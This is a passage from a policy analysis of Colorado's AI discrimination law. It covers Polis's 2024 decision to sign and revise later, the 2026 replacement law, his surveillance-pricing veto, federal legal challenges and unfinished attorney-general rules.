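The first four duties in the table required companies to look for discrimination or act on it, and all four are gone. Most of the remaining duties help one person after one decision. The bookkeeper would see only her own case and could not tell from it that the software scored women lower as a group, and the furniture chain would no longer have to check for that.

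Rodriguez described the new bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements." He was right about the testing but slightly overstated the rest, since companies still have to give notices and reviews.

The new law is stronger in a few places. The 2024 Act did not define human review. The replacement requires a trained reviewer who considers the evidence, can override the decision and does not simply default to the software's output. The new law also voids contract clauses that protect a company from paying for its own discrimination, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A software company could not use such a clause to pass that cost to the furniture chain.

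The replacement also kept advance notice and human review by the deployer, both of which Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had proposed to cut back in their June 2024 letter. In that respect, Polis signed a stronger law than he had asked for two years earlier.

### How much of the weakening was his

Polis's working group wrote most of the replacement, SB 26-189. According to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026), the bill was virtually identical to the group's March draft, with one exception, and Polis had convened the group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

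The exception was the right to cure, which lets a company fix an alleged violation before facing penalties. The group had proposed a ninety-day period. Rodriguez called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card," and he made the proposal somewhat tougher in the bill by cutting the period to sixty days and ending the right to cure in 2030.

But supporters of the Act had been ready to give up some of these protections before the group met. Rodriguez's own bill to amend the Act in spring 2025 would have dropped the duty of care but kept impact assessments. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that before the August session the privacy lawyer David Stauss expected civil society groups to accept a weaker duty of care and to give up the right to appeal and the reports to the attorney general.

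Rodriguez did not blame Polis for the result. He told a Senate committee that the industry had spent enough on the issue to build a new wing at the Capitol, and he said the bill also reflected the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation.

### Support for the replacement

Polis's best reply to his critics is that many of them supported the new law. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labor and consumer groups, called it "a good first step." Its spokesperson, Forseth, had accused Polis nine months earlier of trying to erode or repeal the Act. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Forseth was encouraged to see "a path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination.

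The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, which represents disabled people, testified for the bill on May 5, 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness against it, but several witnesses asked for amendments, including Oduro, Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and the workers' rights group Towards Justice. The House then passed the bill 57 to 6, and the Senate passed it 34 to 1. Titone was among its sponsors.

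Polis also cited the working group's unanimous agreement, but it came with conditions. Titone described "many caveats," and KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that the Colorado Technology Association said its vote depended on "targeted revisions." Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who served on the group, said all sides had made concessions. Because the group met privately, outsiders cannot easily judge who conceded most. Businesses were pleased with the rewrite, and Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) counts it among their major wins.

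The votes show that legislators preferred the new law to their remaining alternatives, but not that they preferred it to the original Act. Mabrey voted yes because he thought some regulation was better than none, but said the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people. He wanted them to be able to sue for themselves. Legislators also had little time to improve the bill, which Rodriguez introduced late on May 1, less than two weeks before the session ended. Weiser had already agreed to suspend enforcement of the original Act because of the lawsuit against it.

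"Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said.

### The surveillance pricing veto

On June 2, 2026, less than three weeks after signing the replacement, Polis vetoed HB 26-1210, a bill Mabrey had sponsored to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices and wages. For example, a store can use someone's browsing history to estimate the most they would pay for a product and charge them that much.

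Polis thought the surveillance pricing bill was too broad. It would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices," he wrote, and many Coloradans would lose discounts. EPIC, which had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that this "just isn't true," because the bill exempted a long list of discounts. Legislators had amended it to allow loyalty and rewards programs, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Governor Polis* (2026). Polis knew about the exemptions but worried that they would miss some acceptable discounts.

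The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that he also called the bill redundant because the new AI law already requires companies to tell people when they use AI in consequential decisions. This is the weaker of his arguments, because the AI law requires disclosure, while HB 26-1210 would have banned the practice. The AI law also covers only certain areas, such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance, so it would not apply to the price of groceries or a plane ticket. Its rules on pay cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which could leave out drivers whom Uber and Lyft treat as contractors.

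Critics who already thought Polis favored the industry saw the veto as further evidence. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, said in the group's *Gov. Polis's Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech* (2026) that Polis "chose to side with the dominant corporations." Mabrey promised to bring the bill back next session and challenged the Democrats running to succeed Polis to say whether they would sign it, Common Dreams (2026) reported.

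## Whether signing first and revising later worked

Polis got a lighter law before anyone had to comply with the Act, which is roughly what he said he wanted when he signed it. But it took the legislature three attempts, and the replacement law still depends on rules that the attorney general's office was debating with companies and consumer groups in late 2026.

### How signing changed the bargaining

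If a governor signs a bill with a distant start date, it takes effect on that date unless the legislature intervenes, whereas a veto leaves the state without a law until the legislature passes another bill. This difference matters a great deal because legislatures often fail to agree.

Once Polis signed the bill in 2024, opponents needed the House, the Senate and Polis to agree to any change. Titone was therefore able to keep the Act as it was in May 2025 by filibustering an attempt to delay it until time ran out. If Polis had vetoed the bill, Rodriguez would have needed the same three to agree before Colorado had any AI law, and a successful filibuster would have left the state without one.

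Polis also lost much of his leverage by signing. He could still veto a revision he disliked, but that would leave the stricter Act in place.

Waiting usually helps the side that is content with the default outcome. Signing the bill gave that advantage to the Act's supporters, where a veto would have given it to the technology companies. Each month brought the Act closer to taking effect and gave companies more reason to settle. Postponing the start date reduced the supporters' advantage, which helps explain why people fought so hard over a few months.

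Whether signing was sensible depended on how likely a revision was. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Polis valued a good revision at 1, no law at 0 and the unrevised Act at −2. Signing would then have been better than a veto only if the chance of a revision in time was more than two in three. The chance would actually have needed to be higher than that, because a veto would also have left some chance of a better bill later.

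Signing the Act first and revising it later nearly failed. The working group published its draft on March 17, 2026, more than six weeks after the original start date of February 1. If legislators had not postponed the Act in August 2025, it would probably have taken effect unrevised before the draft was published.

The supporters' advantage also depended on companies believing that Colorado would enforce the Act. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez undermined that belief within a month of the signing by promising to change the law. In May 2025 Weiser, the only official who could enforce the Act, called it "problematic" in an interview with The Colorado Sun (2025). He said it was "not a great situation" to have a law on the way that he, the governor and its sponsor all thought needed changing.

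### The corner Polis painted himself into

The Gazette's editorial *A flawed AI bill Polis might have to sign*, published on the last day of the 2026 session, argued that Polis might have no choice but to sign the replacement for the 2024 Act because he had "painted himself into a corner" two years earlier. If he refused, the "far worse" Act would take effect. The newspaper would have preferred no law. It thought the replacement was "a marked improvement" but still likely to do more harm than good.

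The logic is sound, but The Gazette overstated how little choice Polis had. A federal court had already put enforcement on hold, so a veto would not have exposed companies to penalties immediately. Polis also did not seem to feel forced to sign. His own working group had written most of the bill, and his spokesperson called it "a nation-leading model," according to Duball in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. The editorial described the position of someone who wanted no state law, and it is unclear whether Polis still wanted that, or ever had.

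Apart from Rodriguez's limits on the right to cure, legislators kept close to the working group's draft, though they could have sent Polis a much tougher bill if they knew he could hardly risk a veto. They may have held back partly because the Act had become a weaker threat. The Trump administration had issued an executive order against such laws in December 2025, before the group finished its work. xAI's lawsuit, filed in April, came too late to explain the draft, but it could explain why supporters did not push harder in May.

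Signing may still have helped the law's supporters get broader rules. Connecticut, where the veto threat had stopped the companion bill, passed its own AI law in 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, its rules on automated decisions focus on employment, while Colorado's cover seven areas, including housing, lending and health care. The two states differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

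### What analysts made of the approach

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Polis's signing statement "read more like it could have been a veto notice," but praised it as "a cogent and accurate assessment" of the burdens the Act would create and said other states should heed it. Thierer did not explain why Polis would approve burdens he understood so well. He was criticizing the Act, and he valued Polis as a Democrat who would make the same criticisms.

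A year later, R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* argued that lawmakers should wait until companies have introduced their products, then study any resulting harm and consult widely before regulating. It said Colorado had done this backwards. The legislature's task force, which met after the Act passed, "offered no concrete solutions" in its January 2025 report.

Waiting for harm also has a drawback, because people like the rejected bookkeeper often cannot tell that software has treated them unfairly. But the institute was right that it is harder to consult people after a bill is signed than before. By then each side knows what it will get if the talks fail, and the side that likes that outcome has less reason to compromise.

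In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) also told a Senate committee that the 2024 bill had "moved quickly through the legislative process" and would have benefited from more reflection, unlike the state's earlier privacy law. He thought companies that only use AI (deployers) should disclose it but should not have to carry out costly impact assessments. He wanted developers to do those instead, and start-ups to be exempt. He also warned that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

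Weiser was mainly criticizing the legislature. He did not say Polis should have vetoed the bill, and he had joined Polis in promising to revise it. But a year after the signing he was asking for another year, and his account undercuts the idea that a late start date gives a state enough time to revise a law.

By contrast, Michael Simon, writing in Business Law Today after the August 2025 special session, thought wholesale changes to the Act were becoming "practically impossible" with the new deadline only months away. He called it a law that "has found its footing and refuses to be moved," pointing out that it had survived an amending bill, a push for federal preemption and about 150 lobbyists with only its start date changed.

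Less than nine months later the legislature repealed and replaced the Act. Simon had acknowledged that the 2026 session would be the industry's best remaining chance, but he misjudged why the Act had lasted. It survived 2025 because no particular replacement could win a majority, so it could fall as soon as the parties agreed on a text. He expected the deadline to protect the Act, but it gave legislators a reason to pass the working group's bill in under two weeks.

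Stefani Langehennig, who studies AI and policymaking at the University of Denver, took a middle position in *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation*. Before the replacement passed, she wrote that the boldness that made Colorado first "also made the law vulnerable." She recommended "small ball" policymaking, with clearer definitions, pilot programs to test the rules before full enforcement, and studies of the rules' effects on innovation and fairness. She noted that the European Union was phasing in its own AI law.

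Langehennig still saw the Act as a possible first step toward better rules, which is probably the best general defense of signing first. But Colorado got little of that benefit because the Act never took effect. The people revising it could draw on two years of argument about what would happen, but had no complaints, enforcement cases or actual compliance costs to learn from.

### The cost of preparing

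Companies had to decide how much to spend on duties that might be removed. Grande reported in August 2025 that the delay left them still unsure of the scope of their liability (*'Still A Mess'*). Argento, Gordon and Wang described a "nail-biting period" in which employers did not know whether to go ahead with their preparations (*Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*).

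If the furniture chain had followed the advice Simon gave in 2025, it would have begun designing impact assessments and a risk management program, reviewing its contracts with software companies, and training its staff. In May 2026 it would have learned that it needed neither the assessments nor the program. A competitor that ignored the Act would have saved the money the chain spent on them. This could make companies less likely to take the state's next start date seriously.

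Some of the work would still be useful. The chain must still give notices, explain rejections and arrange human reviews, and its contract review would help with the new rules on who pays for discrimination. But if it had listed only its AI systems, it would have to check its other software too, because the replacement law covers software that processes personal data and computes an output, whether or not it is AI. Arnold & Porter warned that this could include ordinary scoring tools.

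None of these lawyers estimated the cost, and law firms have some reason to encourage preparation because they sell compliance advice. Still, the basic complaint is hard to dispute. Argento and colleagues added that even the new start date leaves employers relatively little time to prepare.

### The five promises, two years on

The June 2024 letter is a fairer standard for judging the revision than either side's hopes, because Polis signed it and it made specific promises. The table compares those promises with the 2026 replacement law.

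| Promise | What the 2026 law does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems, in line with federal measures and other states | Covers somewhat fewer decisions but more kinds of software, with a lower threshold than California's | Partly met |
| Regulate developers instead of smaller companies that use their software | Ends deployers' costliest duties and divides liability by fault, but still puts most of the remaining work on deployers | Partly met |
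| Replace advance disclosure with investigation afterwards | Keeps a short advance notice and moves the details to after a rejection | Partly met |
| Treat the right of appeal as a complaint to the attorney general | Keeps human review by the deployer | Not met |
| Consider other ways to welcome innovation, especially by young companies, while preventing discrimination | Lets companies fix many violations before penalties until 2030, but gives start-ups no general exemption | Partly met |

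The first result is the most debatable. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, found that the new law raises the threshold for covering a system, though subtle changes in wording may widen some categories of decision (FPF 2026). Under the 2024 Act, a system's output only had to be capable of changing the outcome of a decision. Now the output must actually affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor.

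That is still stricter than California's rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained about this difference. California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) described the two states' lists of covered decisions as "a tangled web of overlaps." Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) had said they did not want Colorado to create "one of 50 distinct regulatory frameworks," but a company working in both states will need to follow two different sets of rules.

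On the second promise, small companies gained less than they might have expected. They no longer face impact assessments, but the smallest deployers could already avoid those under the 2024 Act. Colorado's new law applies to companies of any size, while California excludes many small businesses, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The division of liability is a clearer gain. If the furniture chain used the ranking software as its maker intended and the software discriminated, the maker would be liable for its share of the fault, and the chain would not automatically have to cover that share.

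For the third, Woodruff's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) reported that the bill would replace the detailed advance notice with a simple statement that deployers use the technology. FPF's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* called the whole revision a "fundamental shift" from preventing algorithmic discrimination to transparency, a bigger change than the letter had announced.

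The failure of the fourth promise helps the bookkeeper, who can still ask the chain for a human review. The value of that right will depend on the meaning of "commercially reasonable." Argento and colleagues suggest that an employer could refuse if adding a human process would cost more than the software saves. She could then only complain to the attorney general, much as the letter had proposed.

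These results only partly reflect Polis's performance, because the three men promised to work on revisions and could not commit the legislature to passing them. But they did control the schedule they announced, which was to start before the 2025 session and finish "well before" February 2026. The replacement came more than three months after that date.

### The federal challenges

Revision was also supposed to give companies rules they could rely on. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the Act violated the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It claimed that the Act violated equal protection by "compelling and authorizing discrimination" based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

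The lawsuit showed a drawback of signing a law while criticizing it. The complaint by xAI (2026) cited Polis's signing statement, the June 2024 letter and his May 2025 plea for a delay. News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* noted that it quoted his reservations "approvingly." If Polis had vetoed the bill over the same concerns, xAI would have had no law to challenge.

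There is no sign that Polis's words affected the court. Arnold & Porter explained that the judge paused enforcement because the Act was likely to be replaced, and did not rule on whether it was constitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order gave xAI 28 days after a replacement law or final rules to renew its request for an injunction or amend its complaint. EPIC thought the replacement might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions in dispute. So revising the Act probably made it easier to defend.

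The revision did not satisfy the federal government. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. The FTC said Colorado's new version "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one and that federal law may override it. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FTC reasoned that the threat of liability for discrimination could push developers to alter what their models produce, which could itself mislead consumers.

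This argument looks weaker against the replacement than against the 2024 Act. The new law mostly applies Colorado's existing discrimination law to automated decisions, so the FTC would have to explain why a company may not be held to that same law when it uses software. A policy statement also cannot settle the question the way a court ruling or an act of Congress could. But companies now have to plan for a state law that a federal agency has said may be invalid. Polis had asked for a single federal standard to replace state rules. If the argument prevailed, it would remove some of Colorado's protections without creating that standard.

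### The unfinished rules

The replacement law leaves important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules before January 1, 2027. The 2024 Act made such rules optional, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Weiser's office filed its first draft on August 11, revised it on October 6 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. The hearing date left under ten weeks before the deadline, and by early December the office did not appear to have published a final version.

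The law applies only if software "materially influences" a decision, so the biggest question is when it does. Suppose a manager at the furniture chain saw the bookkeeper's low ranking, also read her application, and rejected her. The October draft would presume that the ranking influenced the decision, because the manager had reviewed it and it matched the result. The chain could rebut that presumption by showing that the manager had independently reviewed substantial information about her.

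In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber that this "conflates correlation with causation." The objection is fair, because a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. But only the chain knows how its manager decided, so the bookkeeper would seldom succeed if she had to prove the software's influence herself.

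The draft would also require companies to name the sources of a person's data, including specific data brokers, and to disclose the person's score or rank on request. The bookkeeper could then find out who supplied a wrong employment date. Crenshaw wanted companies to name only categories of sources, and said disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model.

Business groups again asked for more time. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, said its members needed "considerably more time," and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step, but warned that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. In July they had asked the office to close loopholes in the law itself. These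 disputes are much the same as those over the 2024 Act, and came about as close to the deadline.

Weiser will soon have more say over the law than Polis. CBS News' *Colorado's Governor elect Phil Weiser says "adjustments" may be needed* reports that he won the November 2026 election for governor. He agreed with Polis that the 2024 Act needed fixing, but he opposed the federal moratorium and wanted states to be free to experiment. The replacement is also close to what he requested in his 2025 testimony, so he may have less reason than Polis did to seek another rewrite, although the legislature could start one in its 2027 session.

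For now, his office has only assured companies that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reported that Griswold was elected attorney general, and she will decide whether to honor the assurance.
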